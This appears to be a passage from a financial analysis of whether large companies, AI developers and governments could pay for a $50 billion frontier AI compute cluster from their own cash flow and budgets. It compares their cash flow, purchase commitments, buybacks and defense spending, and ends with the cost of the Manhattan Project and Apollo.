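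Alphabet's promises are larger still. It has signed $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that have not started yet, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). It has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. These cost Alphabet nothing unless the tenants fail to pay, but they help the owners borrow money they might not get otherwise. Google also has a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture that has a $16.8 billion contract with Google. Crux's payments will count towards Google's operating cash flow, even if the money came from Crux's other investors or lenders.

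A company whose free cash flow is around zero even after leasing on this scale is not covering its spending from its own cash flow. None of this is improper, and the companies disclose much of it.

### One cluster instead of several

A company that spends $200 billion a year on capital projects spends enough to buy four $50 billion clusters. To pay for one itself, it would need to give up some of its other clusters, warehouses, satellites or offices. The table compares the price of one such cluster with each company's operating cash flow and spending plans. The cash flow figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta cover the last 12 months, though Meta's is an estimate. Those for Microsoft and Oracle are four times the latest quarter, which may overstate their annual cash flow.

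| $ billion a year | Operating cash flow | Planned capital expenditure | Cash left after one $50 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 168 | 220 | 118 |
| Microsoft | 232 | 170 | 182 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 195–205 | 130 |
| Meta | about 135 | 135–145 | about 85 |
| Oracle | 92 | 90–95 | 42 |

All five companies appear able to pay for a cluster from their own cash flow, four of them by a wide margin. Most clusters take more than a year to build, so the cost of one would be closer to $25 billion a year. For Amazon, that is 11% of this year's planned spending.

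Microsoft might be able to pay for a $50 billion cluster without cutting its existing plans, dividends or share buybacks. Its *FY27 Q1* release puts dividends and buybacks for the quarter at $10.2 billion. If free cash flow stayed at $18.6 billion a quarter, Microsoft could fund the cluster in a year and a half while continuing these payments, or in about nine months if it suspended them. Its free cash flow may well shrink, however, so waiting could make the cluster harder to fund.

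The cash left over also has to pay for replacing old servers, and depreciation is a rough guide to that cost. Alphabet's depreciation of property and equipment was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $33 billion a year. After that and a $50 billion cluster, Alphabet would have about $96 billion a year for dividends, other data centers and everything else. It could therefore spend $50 billion every year rather than just once, at least for now, though its depreciation is growing by about half each year.

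A more serious problem is that the companies may no longer be free to cut spending. Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Paying for these evenly until the end of 2031 would take about $176 billion a year, almost all of its current operating cash flow. The true figure is lower because some contracts run beyond 2031 and some payments are running costs already deducted from operating cash flow. Even so, if Alphabet cancelled half of its plan now, it would save less than half of the money.

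But Alphabet would not have to cancel much. A contract to buy chips rarely specifies which building they go into, so Alphabet could fill one big site with servers it has already promised to buy and leave other sites half empty. Its total spending would not fall, and it would still need lenders to pay for everything it has signed. Whether the cluster then counts as self-funded depends partly on bookkeeping. Control depends on whether lenders could stop the cluster by refusing new loans. They probably couldn't, because Alphabet would run short of money for something else first.

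#### Promises to customers

Customer contracts are a harder constraint, because those customers want the same chips. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers, Oracle $664 billion, AWS $578 billion and Alphabet $568 billion, for a total of about $2.5 trillion. Not all of it is for AI, and the contracts run for years, but there isn't much spare computing capacity to redirect. Jassy told investors that customers were taking up Amazon's new AI chips almost as fast as the company installed them (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

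A cloud company that kept a cluster for itself would lose the rent from customers. A gigawatt of servers costs its owner around $8.5 billion a year, including a return on the money invested, so the rent is presumably at least that much. Amazon could afford to lose this amount, which is about 5% of its operating cash flow. Breaking contracts would also bring penalties and lose customers' trust, so the cheapest option would be to set aside an unfinished site that nobody has booked yet.

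Meta has an advantage here because it earns most of its money from advertising rather than from renting out computers. Oracle is in the opposite position. In a single quarter it reportedly supplied customers with 850 megawatts of AI computing capacity, nearly enough for a frontier cluster. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Oracle's chips in Abilene. If Oracle took back such a site, it would lose the contract and probably the advance payments that support its cash flow. The $42 billion left for Oracle in the table is therefore mostly theoretical, and Oracle can build frontier clusters only because customers and lenders want it to.

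#### What shareholders can do

Shareholders have reacted differently to the spending. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it announced its results. Alphabet's fell 9.8%, according to *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Meta's rose more than 5% on the day it announced negative free cash flow and a new class of stock. Microsoft's rose about 2%.

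Investors seem willing to accept a cash shortfall as long as sales are growing fast enough. They didn't punish Meta for burning cash, and its revenue was higher than analysts expected, while Amazon's and Alphabet's fell short. Investors might be less tolerant if a company turned away paying customers to train a bigger model of its own.

A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash. It makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive and employees' stock less valuable, and it may lead the board to replace the chief executive. That threat is weaker at Alphabet and Meta, where founders control most of the votes. A company that needs to sell shares every quarter can't ignore a bad week in the market, but one that had cut its plans back to what it earns could, although most chief executives would strongly dislike doing so.

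Amazon could also sell some of what it owns. In the second quarter it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, according to its release *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*. The gain was only on paper, but the stake's value rose by roughly the price of a cluster in three months. Selling that much of the stake would take time and could lower its price, and Amazon might not want to loosen its ties with Anthropic, one of its largest customers.

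### What forecasters expect from 2027 to 2029

Spending will probably keep rising. Gerut reports that analysts expect capital expenditure on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Melissa Otto, who leads research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, collected the forecasts. According to Platformonomics, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027.

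Operating cash flow is unlikely to catch up that soon. If the five companies' operating cash flow grows by 23% a year from its third-quarter level, it will reach about $950 billion in 2027. That would be about $250 billion less than the $1.2 trillion of spending, assuming that the analysts' total covers roughly the same companies. At 13% growth, Alphabet's rate over the first nine months of 2026, the gap would be more than $300 billion. Goldman Sachs analysts forecast more borrowing than that, $420 billion in 2027, but companies also borrow to repay old debts and to build up reserves, as Alphabet just did.

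Whether cash flow will cover spending in 2028 depends on how much the new data centers earn. Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise it from $184 billion to about $361 billion a year. If AWS kept its current operating margin of 39%, it would earn about $68 billion a year more than now, and Amazon's operating cash flow would reach at least $236 billion. That would cover capital expenditure at this year's level of $220 billion, but not the $317 billion Amazon would spend in 2028 if it raised the budget by 20% a year. Amazon has already told investors to expect meaningfully higher capital expenditure in 2027.

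Oracle expects about half of its $664 billion of contracts to turn into revenue within three years, by late 2029. That is roughly $110 billion a year, compared with total revenue of at least $90 billion this fiscal year. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, argues that each project generates plenty of free cash once it is fully running. Both the revenue and the cash depend on a small number of AI developers being able to pay their bills.

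More borrowing alone would not stop the larger companies from paying for a cluster. At 5% interest, $420 billion of new debt costs $21 billion a year, about 2% of the five companies' projected operating cash flow in 2027. A slump in demand for AI would do more damage. Cloud revenue would fall while rents and purchase commitments stayed the same, and if tenants went bankrupt, Alphabet would have to pay out on its $98.5 billion of guarantees. But chips would probably be much cheaper by then, and a company with income from advertising or software might find it easier than before to buy enough for a cluster.

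## Which other companies have enough cash?

Outside the five large cloud companies, Nvidia, Apple and Berkshire Hathaway could each pay for a $50 billion cluster without outside capital. Nvidia and Apple could do so every year if they cut their share buybacks, and Berkshire could do so every year for about six years from its savings. Some chipmakers could probably pay for one cluster. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX could not pay for one from what they earn, though a developer can raise enough money by listing on the stock market.

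The table uses the companies' own results, converted to dollars at approximate exchange rates. The rows cover different years, so the table is better for telling $30 billion from $100 billion than for ranking companies.

| Company | Free cash flow, $ billion a year | Cash minus debt, $ billion | Existing claims on the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 140 (first half of fiscal 2027, doubled) | at most 32 | $390 billion of supply commitments; buybacks and dividends of about $110 billion a year |
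| Apple | 99 (fiscal 2025) | 34 | Buybacks and dividends of $106 billion a year |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 12 (2024) | about 230 | Insurance claims; a pledge to keep at least $30 billion |
| Saudi Aramco | 85 (2024) | about −20 | Dividends of $124 billion in 2024 |
| TSMC | about 32 (2025) | about 70 | New factories; dividends of about $15 billion a year |
| Samsung Electronics | about 15 (2024) | about 63 | New factories |
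| SK Hynix | – | about 9 (2025) | New factories |
| Broadcom | 27 (fiscal 2025) | about −51 | Debt repayments; dividends of about $11 billion a year |
| Alibaba | about 10 (year to March 2025) | about 50 | A three-year, $53 billion plan for AI and cloud computing |
| Tencent | about 21 (2024) | about 11 | Buybacks, dividends and data centers |
| SpaceX | – | −13 (early 2026) | Capital expenditure of $10.1 billion a quarter |

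### Nvidia

Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than the price of a cluster, but its cash flow is much lower than its profit. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports a profit of $59.7 billion for the previous quarter but free cash flow of only $21.3 billion. The profit included a $7.8 billion gain on shares in other companies. Nvidia had given some large customers longer to pay, so customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July. Taxes and a growing stock of parts also used cash.

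Free cash flow varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and it was $48.6 billion in the quarter before. It totaled $69.9 billion for the half-year, a rate of about $140 billion a year. That would pay for a $50 billion cluster in a little over four months, or one of the $100 billion campuses in under nine.

Nvidia has less cash than its size suggests. It held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities in July, but $25 billion of that came from bonds it issued during the quarter. Without that borrowing, the total would have fallen by $18.7 billion, partly because Nvidia returned $26 billion to shareholders, more than its free cash flow.

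#### Commitments to suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly because it was buying memory years ahead. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to 财联社's report on its earnings call. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

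As long as customers keep buying, Nvidia can cover its $390 billion in commitments from sales, so subtracting that sum from its cash would understate what it can spend. Its gross margin is 75%, which means it sells its products for about four times what they cost to make, and its free cash flow already deducts what it pays suppliers.

Nvidia's purchase commitments become dangerous if demand falls. Of the July total, $92 billion was due within six months, about twice what its products had cost it in the previous six. If Nvidia owed that much for memory it could not use, it would quickly stop looking rich. It would also have a lot of unsold chips, which might make it easier to build its own cluster, at least in terms of hardware.

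Nvidia's guarantees carry a similar risk. They had reached $118 billion by October, and most of that supports one site in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. Nvidia pays only if its partners default, which they are most likely to do when Nvidia's own sales are falling.

#### Buybacks

Nvidia spends more of its cash on buybacks than on anything else, and it can stop them. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October and had authority to buy back another $227.3 billion of shares, which it plans to do by the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. That would require about $45 billion a quarter for five quarters, more than the $35 billion in free cash flow it averaged per quarter in the first half of the year.

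If Nvidia carries out the plan, it will have nothing left for a cluster and may have to borrow again. But a buyback authorization doesn't require a company to buy any shares. If Nvidia continued buybacks at the recent pace of about $110 billion a year, it would have around $30 billion a year left. It could then buy a $50 billion cluster every year by cutting buybacks by $20 billion a year.

#### A cluster at cost price

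Nvidia could build a cluster for less than other buyers because it would get its own hardware at cost. It expects each generation of hardware at the 4.25-gigawatt Ohio site to bring in $150–200 billion, or $35–47 billion per gigawatt. At a 75% gross margin, supplying that hardware costs Nvidia $9–12 billion per gigawatt. With land, buildings and power equipment, a gigawatt might cost it about $25 billion in cash. Bernstein's 2025 estimate, in which Nvidia's gross profit made up 29% of a site's cost, implies a smaller saving, with each gigawatt costing Nvidia about $35 billion.

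The saving is only in cash, because while chips are scarce, Nvidia loses a sale for every rack it keeps. A gigawatt's worth of racks would sell for about twice the $20 billion of Vera Rubin products that Nvidia sold in their first quarter on the market.

So far Nvidia has preferred to rent computing power. It spent $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in the first half of the fiscal year, but it has committed $29 billion to cloud services and $25 billion to data-center leases for its own research. Its uses for this computing power include designing chips and training its Nemotron models. Building a cluster would be a smaller change for Nvidia than it might seem, since the company already develops AI models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models.

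### Apple and Berkshire Hathaway

In the year to September 2025, Apple had free cash flow of $99 billion and spent $91 billion on buybacks and $15 billion on dividends. It could have paid for a $50 billion cluster and its dividends out of that cash flow by cutting buybacks to $34 billion, and could do the same every year if its cash flow held up. It also had $132 billion in cash and securities, or $34 billion after subtracting its debt.

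Apple's capital expenditure that year was only about $13 billion. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of AI models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple evidently could afford to train a frontier model itself but decided to buy one from Google.

Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built, has far more cash but takes in less. *伯克希尔三季报* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, puts its cash and short-term US Treasury bills at $377.4 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $365.5 billion in June. MarketWatch's *The biggest takeaway from Berkshire Hathaway's latest quarter* (2026) gives about $357 billion, down 2%.

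The lower figure probably subtracts what Berkshire owed for Treasury bills it had bought but not yet paid for, as Berkshire does in its own reports. A fall of 2% to $357 billion implies about $364 billion in June, almost the same as Yicai's figure for that month. The gap therefore grew from around $1 billion to $20 billion in three months, and the amount owed for Treasury bills can change that fast. The $357 billion figure is the better measure of what Berkshire could spend.

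#### How much the insurers need

Berkshire's insurers collect premiums now, pay claims later, and invest the money in between. This money, called float, came to about $176 billion in September 2025. Berkshire also has around $125 billion of debt, much of it at its railroad and energy businesses, which have their own income to repay it.

Even on very cautious assumptions, Berkshire could pay for one cluster. If it set aside cash to cover all its debt and float, it would still have about $56 billion, plus $333.6 billion of shares in other companies. In practice it needs to reserve much less, because policyholders don't all claim at once and new premiums keep arriving. Buffett pledged that Berkshire would always hold more than $30 billion in cash. If it kept only that much, it could buy six $50 billion clusters.

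Berkshire's income would not quite pay for a frontier AI cluster every year. Its operating earnings were $37 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $49 billion a year, and some of that has to go into track, power lines and other equipment. Free cash flow was about $12 billion in 2024, when Berkshire paid unusually high taxes on shares it had sold.

Greg Abel, who took over as Berkshire's chief executive this year, has been more willing to spend than Buffett was in his last years in the job. Berkshire spent $16.2 billion on two acquisitions and $14.4 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026. It also bought shares in Alphabet's $10 billion private sale, which helped to pay for AI infrastructure, so Berkshire is already funding AI clusters as an outside investor. Alphabet is now its largest shareholding.

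### Chipmakers and Saudi Aramco

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, had about $70 billion in cash after debt at the end of 2025, enough for one cluster. But it planned to spend $52–56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, so a cluster would cost it about as much as a full year of expansion. TSMC also makes chips to other companies' designs and can't keep them, so it would have to buy the finished processors from Nvidia or another customer.

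Samsung and SK Hynix make memory, and their figures in the table are almost certainly too low for late 2026. Nvidia's supply commitments rose by $160 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory, and Bernstein expects the price of the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's racks to triple. Much of that money will go to these two companies and their American rival Micron. Samsung could probably have paid for a cluster before the boom. SK Hynix had only $9 billion after debt and could not have, but it may be able to now. Memory prices have crashed many times, so neither company can count on having $50 billion a year to spare.

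Broadcom, which helps Google and others design custom AI chips, had free cash flow of $27 billion in fiscal 2025. It could pay for a cluster built over two years if it suspended its dividend and did not have to repay any debt in that time. But its debts exceeded its cash by about $51 billion, so its lenders would have good reason to object.

Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has enough cash flow each year to pay for a cluster. But in 2024 its dividends, which go mostly to the Saudi state, exceeded its free cash flow, so it would have to cut them or borrow to build one.

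### Chinese technology companies

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei have less money than the largest American tech companies and can't buy the same chips. Alibaba had about $50 billion in cash after debt in March 2025, just enough for one cluster at American prices. A month earlier it had announced a plan to spend about the same amount, 380 billion yuan ($53 billion), on AI and cloud computing over three years.

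ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private, so its finances are less certain. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it was heading for a profit of about $50 billion that year, and the *Financial Times* reported that it planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. If both reports are right, ByteDance could pay for a cluster over two years and is probably the strongest of the four. Tencent's free cash flow, at its 2024 level of $21 billion a year, would cover a cluster in about two and a half years. Huawei's operating cash flow in 2024 was only about $12 billion, before any capital expenditure.

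These companies also need to get enough AI chips. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips to China made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion, while the servers and networking for one gigawatt cost around $26 billion. When Nvidia forecast the following quarter, it assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China. Tencent told investors in late 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips.

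Huawei's chips are the main alternative, but they provide much less computing per megawatt, so $50 billion buys less computing in China than in the United States unless the site is far cheaper to build. Huawei has an advantage over the other three because it doesn't have to pay a supplier's profit margin on its own chips, but it still has to find factories that can make them.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, where American rules allow it. This gets around part of the shortage at home, but the owner of the chips pays for the cluster and can cut off access. A Chinese company rich enough to fund its own cluster may therefore still depend on someone else's capital.

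### AI developers and the money from listings

The companies that most want frontier clusters are among the least able to pay for them. OpenAI, for example, had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

OpenAI needs a landlord to build its Ohio site and a supplier to guarantee its rent. SB Energy is building the site, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. To secure the land, power and buildings, Nvidia has agreed to guarantees of up to $105 billion, which take effect in stages as the data centers open. Nvidia says many AI developers and cloud companies are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support.

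Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October 2026, 财联社 reports. To pay for a $50 billion cluster every year, it would need to keep about 62 cents of every dollar of revenue after its other costs, including staff and computing. Nvidia has an operating margin of 67%, but it sells the chips that AI developers have to buy or rent, and no AI developer is likely to come close to margins that high soon.

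Then in November Anthropic went public. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), for a total of about $81 billion. The company itself received at most that much from the base offering, because existing shareholders keep the proceeds of any shares they sold and the banks deduct their fees.

If nearly all the shares were new, Anthropic could pay for one cluster immediately and have about $30 billion left, which is not enough for a second. If it spent $50 billion a year, the proceeds would last less than 20 months, even if the rest of the business covered its own costs.

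SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, acquiring the Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It had $15.85 billion in cash and $29.1 billion of debt. On those figures, it could not have paid for a $50 billion cluster. Its capital expenditure in the first quarter was $10.1 billion, a rate of $40 billion a year, which would have used up its cash in less than five months without other income.

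SpaceX went public in June. It would have needed to raise about $34 billion from the listing to pass a test that counts only cash on hand and requires $50 billion, and $63 billion to have $50 billion left after its debts. Without the listing money, it would have $15.85 billion. Excluding new funding in the same way would leave Anthropic with its earlier savings, much of which also came from investors.

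A newly listed developer can spend the money it raised on a cluster that its shareholders dislike. But unless that cluster raises its profits enough to pay for the next one, the developer will need new investors or lenders within a year or two.

### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX wants to put some of its future computing in space, where solar panels can work almost all the time and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk assumed that each ton of satellite could support 100 kilowatts of computing.

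On that assumption, one gigawatt weighs 10,000 tons, or 100 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tons. Whether this saves money depends mostly on the price of a launch. Epoch AI puts the cost of the land, buildings and utility works for a gigawatt on Earth at $12 billion. Spread over 10,000 tons, that is:

$12 billion / 10,000,000 kg = $1,200 per kg

The launches, solar panels, radiators and satellite bodies would together have to cost less than $1,200 per kilogram to be cheaper than a site on the ground, or somewhat more if SpaceX counts the electricity it saves. That may be possible with a cheap, fully reusable rocket. But the chips and networking, about $26 billion per gigawatt, cost at least as much in orbit as on the ground, and technicians can't easily replace the ones that fail.

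Orbital data centers would not let SpaceX pay for a frontier cluster without outside capital. Even if the rest of the cluster were free, SpaceX would need $26 billion for the hardware, and it would first have to pay to develop the rockets and satellites. The plan's main attraction is that it avoids shortages of land and power, which money alone can't always fix.

### What boards and shareholders would have to accept

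Apple's and Berkshire's directors could approve a cluster without asking anyone for money, and US courts generally give directors a lot of freedom if they act in good faith and inform themselves first. Shareholders would still see lower profits. If Berkshire swapped $50 billion of Treasury bills that pay 4% for a cluster that it used only for its own research, each year it would lose $2 billion in interest, record about $7.5 billion in depreciation, and pay $1–2 billion for electricity, staff and maintenance. The total, about $11 billion before tax, is roughly a fifth of its operating earnings.

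Berkshire could avoid the loss by renting out the cluster. Many shareholders might approve, but the tenant would then decide what to train. To use the cluster itself, Berkshire would have to hire hundreds of AI researchers and compete with Apple, its largest shareholding. Apple already has researchers, customers and a use for better models, so its board could justify a cluster much more easily. It would mainly have to persuade shareholders used to buybacks of $90 billion a year to accept little more than a third of that.

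Nvidia would risk antagonizing its biggest customers if it built its own cluster. The large cloud companies and others like them accounted for $60 billion of its $108 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter to October. If Nvidia kept a gigawatt of its newest chips while those customers waited, they would have another reason to design their own. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12. The finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company while the board looks for a successor, and an interim chief executive is unlikely to take that risk.

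SpaceX's shareholders have much less power to object, because Musk's special shares let him elect a majority of the board. He could put a cluster ahead of rockets or satellites even if most other investors disagreed. But SpaceX, unlike Apple or Nvidia, may need to sell them more shares, and they could refuse to buy.

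## Which governments could pay from their budgets?

The United States and China could buy a $50 billion frontier cluster every year from tax revenue by making small cuts elsewhere. Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom and India could each pay for one, but only by giving up something their voters would notice. Russia is already spending heavily on its war in Ukraine, and a cluster would cost South Korea more than it spends on defense in a year. The AI programs these governments had announced by the end of 2025 contain much less public money for computing than a cluster costs.

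### Most of a budget already has a recipient

Federal, state and local governments in the United States together spent about $11.6 trillion in 2025, or $50 billion about every day and a half.

Comparing a cluster with total government spending makes it look more affordable than it is, because most of that spending is already committed. The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Roughly three quarters went to pensions, health care, interest and other payments that continue each year without a new vote. Congress sets the rest annually, and about half of that goes to defense. That leaves a little over $900 billion for everything else, from courts to medical research, and a $50 billion cluster would take about 5% of it.

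Interest is the hardest item to cut. The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026), a regular survey of public finances, gives each government's deficit with and without net interest, and the difference is the interest bill. In 2025 it came to 3.6% of GDP in the United States, or about $1.1 trillion, more than the country spent on defense. Britain also spent more on interest than on defense. In India, interest took a quarter of government revenue.

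These claims are growing. Rodrigo Valdés, head of the IMF's fiscal department, listed the causes in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026): new defense spending, pensions and health care for aging populations, climate investment and higher interest rates. According to the IMF, worldwide interest payments rose from 2% to nearly 3% of GDP in four years as governments refinanced old debt at higher rates.

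### Nine budgets compared

The table covers all levels of government. The IMF gives spending and deficits as shares of GDP. The defense figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), which gives them in dollars and as shares of GDP. Dividing the dollar figure by the share gives a rough GDP for each country, which can then be multiplied by the IMF's percentages to get dollar amounts. The results could be off by about 4% because of rounding.

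| 2025, $ billion | Total spending | Deficit | Defense spending | $50 billion as % of spending | $50 billion as % of deficit | $50 billion as % of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,600 | 2,090 | 954 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 6,500 | 1,560 | 336 | 0.8 | 3 | 15 |
| Germany | 2,500 | 134 | 114 | 2.0 | 37 | 44 |
| France | 1,960 | 173 | 68 | 2.6 | 29 | 74 |
| Japan | 1,640 | 49 | 62 | 3.1 | 102 | 80 |
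| United Kingdom | 1,620 | 200 | 89 | 3.1 | 25 | 56 |
| India | 1,140 | 296 | 92 | 4.4 | 17 | 54 |
| Russia | 990 | 99 | 190 | 5.1 | 51 | 26 |
| South Korea | 440 | 26 | 48 | 11 | 194 | 105 |

Defense spending is probably the best comparison, because it is large and governments change it when they feel threatened. A cluster would cost 5% of the American defense budget and 15% of the Chinese one. One of the $100 billion campuses would cost more than Japan, France, the United Kingdom, India or South Korea spent on defense in the year.

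Spreading the payments over two years would halve the percentages. But a national government controls only part of the spending in the table, because states and cities have their own budgets. China's deficit is also larger than the IMF's table shows, because the table covers less of the Chinese state than the estimates in the IMF's annual reports on the country.

Judging by its defense budget alone would overestimate Russia's ability to buy a cluster. The military accounts for 20% of government spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country. Sanctions force Russia to import advanced components through other countries, often at higher prices, so $50 billion would buy it less than a full cluster.

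### Taxes or bonds

All nine governments ran deficits in 2025. If one of them bought a cluster and changed nothing else, it would have to sell more bonds, which are outside capital. The deficit column shows how much each government's borrowing would rise. It would increase by 2% in the United States and double in Japan.

To pay from taxes instead, the United States would need to find an amount equal to 0.4% of its spending, which it could do without much trouble. South Korea would need 11%, or about 5.5% a year for two years, which no democratic government is likely to attempt outside a war. None of the nine governments would qualify if each had to close its whole deficit first. That requirement is equivalent to asking a company to fund its whole plan, which Alphabet can't do even though it could pay for a single cluster.

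Bond investors can force a government to abandon plans that cost this much. In September 2022 the British government announced tax cuts of £45 billion a year, then worth about $50 billion, without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold British bonds, the Bank of England had to intervene, and within weeks the government had reversed most of the cuts and the prime minister had resigned. A permanent tax cut alarms lenders more than a single purchase does, so they might have accepted a cluster. Even so, the episode shows that lenders can constrain a rich country with its own currency over sums well below its total spending.

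Lenders have since become more nervous. 李's *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫* (2026), a Chinese report on the IMF's October forecasts, describes a sell-off in government bonds in September 2026. The IMF now expects American governments to borrow 8.5% of GDP this year, up from 7.1% in 2025, and advanced economies as a group to borrow the most since 2021. 李 says borrowing costs have risen partly because companies are raising money for AI infrastructure. A government that sold bonds to build a cluster would therefore compete with Alphabet and Meta for funds.

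The IMF has called on advanced economies and others to cut spending and deficits, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said the United States could not grow its way out of debt without changing taxes or spending (Lawder and Shalal, 2026, *IMF calls for US to cut deficits amid bond woes*). The advice isn't binding, and the United States has ignored similar advice for years.

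Both law and the bond market limit how much Germany can borrow. The constitutional "debt brake" limits the government's deficit to 0.35% of GDP, or about $17 billion, a third of the price of a cluster. Defense spending above 1% of GDP has been exempt since 2025, so Germany could legally borrow the full price of a cluster it classed as military, but it would depend on bondholders to lend the money. It would have to pay for a civilian cluster from the tax revenue that also funds schools and railways.

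### What governments have actually committed

Announcements of national AI plans often combine public and private money. The table separates the two for programs announced between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

| Government | Public money | Private money announced with it or alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Part of a $1 billion Energy Department partnership with the chipmaker AMD | The rest of that partnership; up to $500 billion for Stargate |
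| European Union | Part of a €20 billion ($23 billion) plan for up to five "AI gigafactories" | Probably most of the €20 billion |
| United Kingdom | About £2 billion ($2.7 billion) for its AI plan | £31 billion ($42 billion) from American technology companies |
| India | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years | $15 billion from Google, $17.5 billion from Microsoft |
| Japan | 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) by 2030 for chips and AI, including loan guarantees | Most of a hoped-for 50 trillion yen over ten years |
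| South Korea | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget | Purchases of about 210,000 Nvidia chips by four companies |
| China | Much of a 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) chip fund and a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI fund | Alibaba's $53 billion plan and similar ones |

OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies were to supply the money for Stargate, which President Trump announced at the White House. The US Energy Department mostly contributes land, power connections and expertise. In its partnership with AMD, the companies provide the capital and the machines, the department hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing power. The department has also offered four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to developers who would build data centers at their own expense.

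The EU's budget covers at most 17% of the capital cost of computing at each AI gigafactory, and the host countries have to at least match that. If they only match it, private investors pay for about two thirds. Each site is supposed to have around 100,000 AI chips and cost €3–5 billion, so even the most expensive would cost about an eighth as much as a frontier cluster.

Britain's public funding includes up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. India set aside about 44% of its AI program's budget for computing, and it pays private companies to rent chips to researchers and start-ups at reduced prices. South Korea's government planned to get about 50,000 Nvidia chips for itself, a fifth of the national total announced in October 2025.

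Japan and China have committed sums close to or above the price of a cluster, but largely to make chips. Much of Japan's money goes to Rapidus, a company trying to manufacture advanced chips. China's commitment of 344 billion yuan comes from the finance ministry, local governments and state-owned banks. The United States made the same choice in 2022, when Congress set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories. These governments seem to think that being able to make chips is worth more than owning a particular cluster, and that companies will buy the chips anyway.

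China may spend more on AI than its national funds suggest. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that Chinese government bodies would invest about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) in AI that year. If that is right, China already spends the price of a cluster each year, though across many projects and provinces. Concentrating that money on one site would require a political decision and enough good chips, but no extra spending.

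Public computing has fallen behind as a result. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles every two years.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who want a national AI project often point to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service compared the costs of the two programs in 2009. The last two rows below give her figures in today's dollars and show what each program's peak share of GDP would equal in today's US economy.

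| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years of spending | 5 | 14 |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | about 1% | about 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | about 0.4% | about 0.4% |
| Total cost, today's dollars | about $33 billion | about $150 billion |
| Peak share of GDP applied to 2025 | about $120 billion a year | about $120 billion a year |

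The whole Manhattan Project cost less, after inflation, than a one-gigawatt cluster does now. Apollo's total is less certain. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society put it at $257 billion in 2020 dollars, using a price index for aerospace work, which has risen faster than prices in general.

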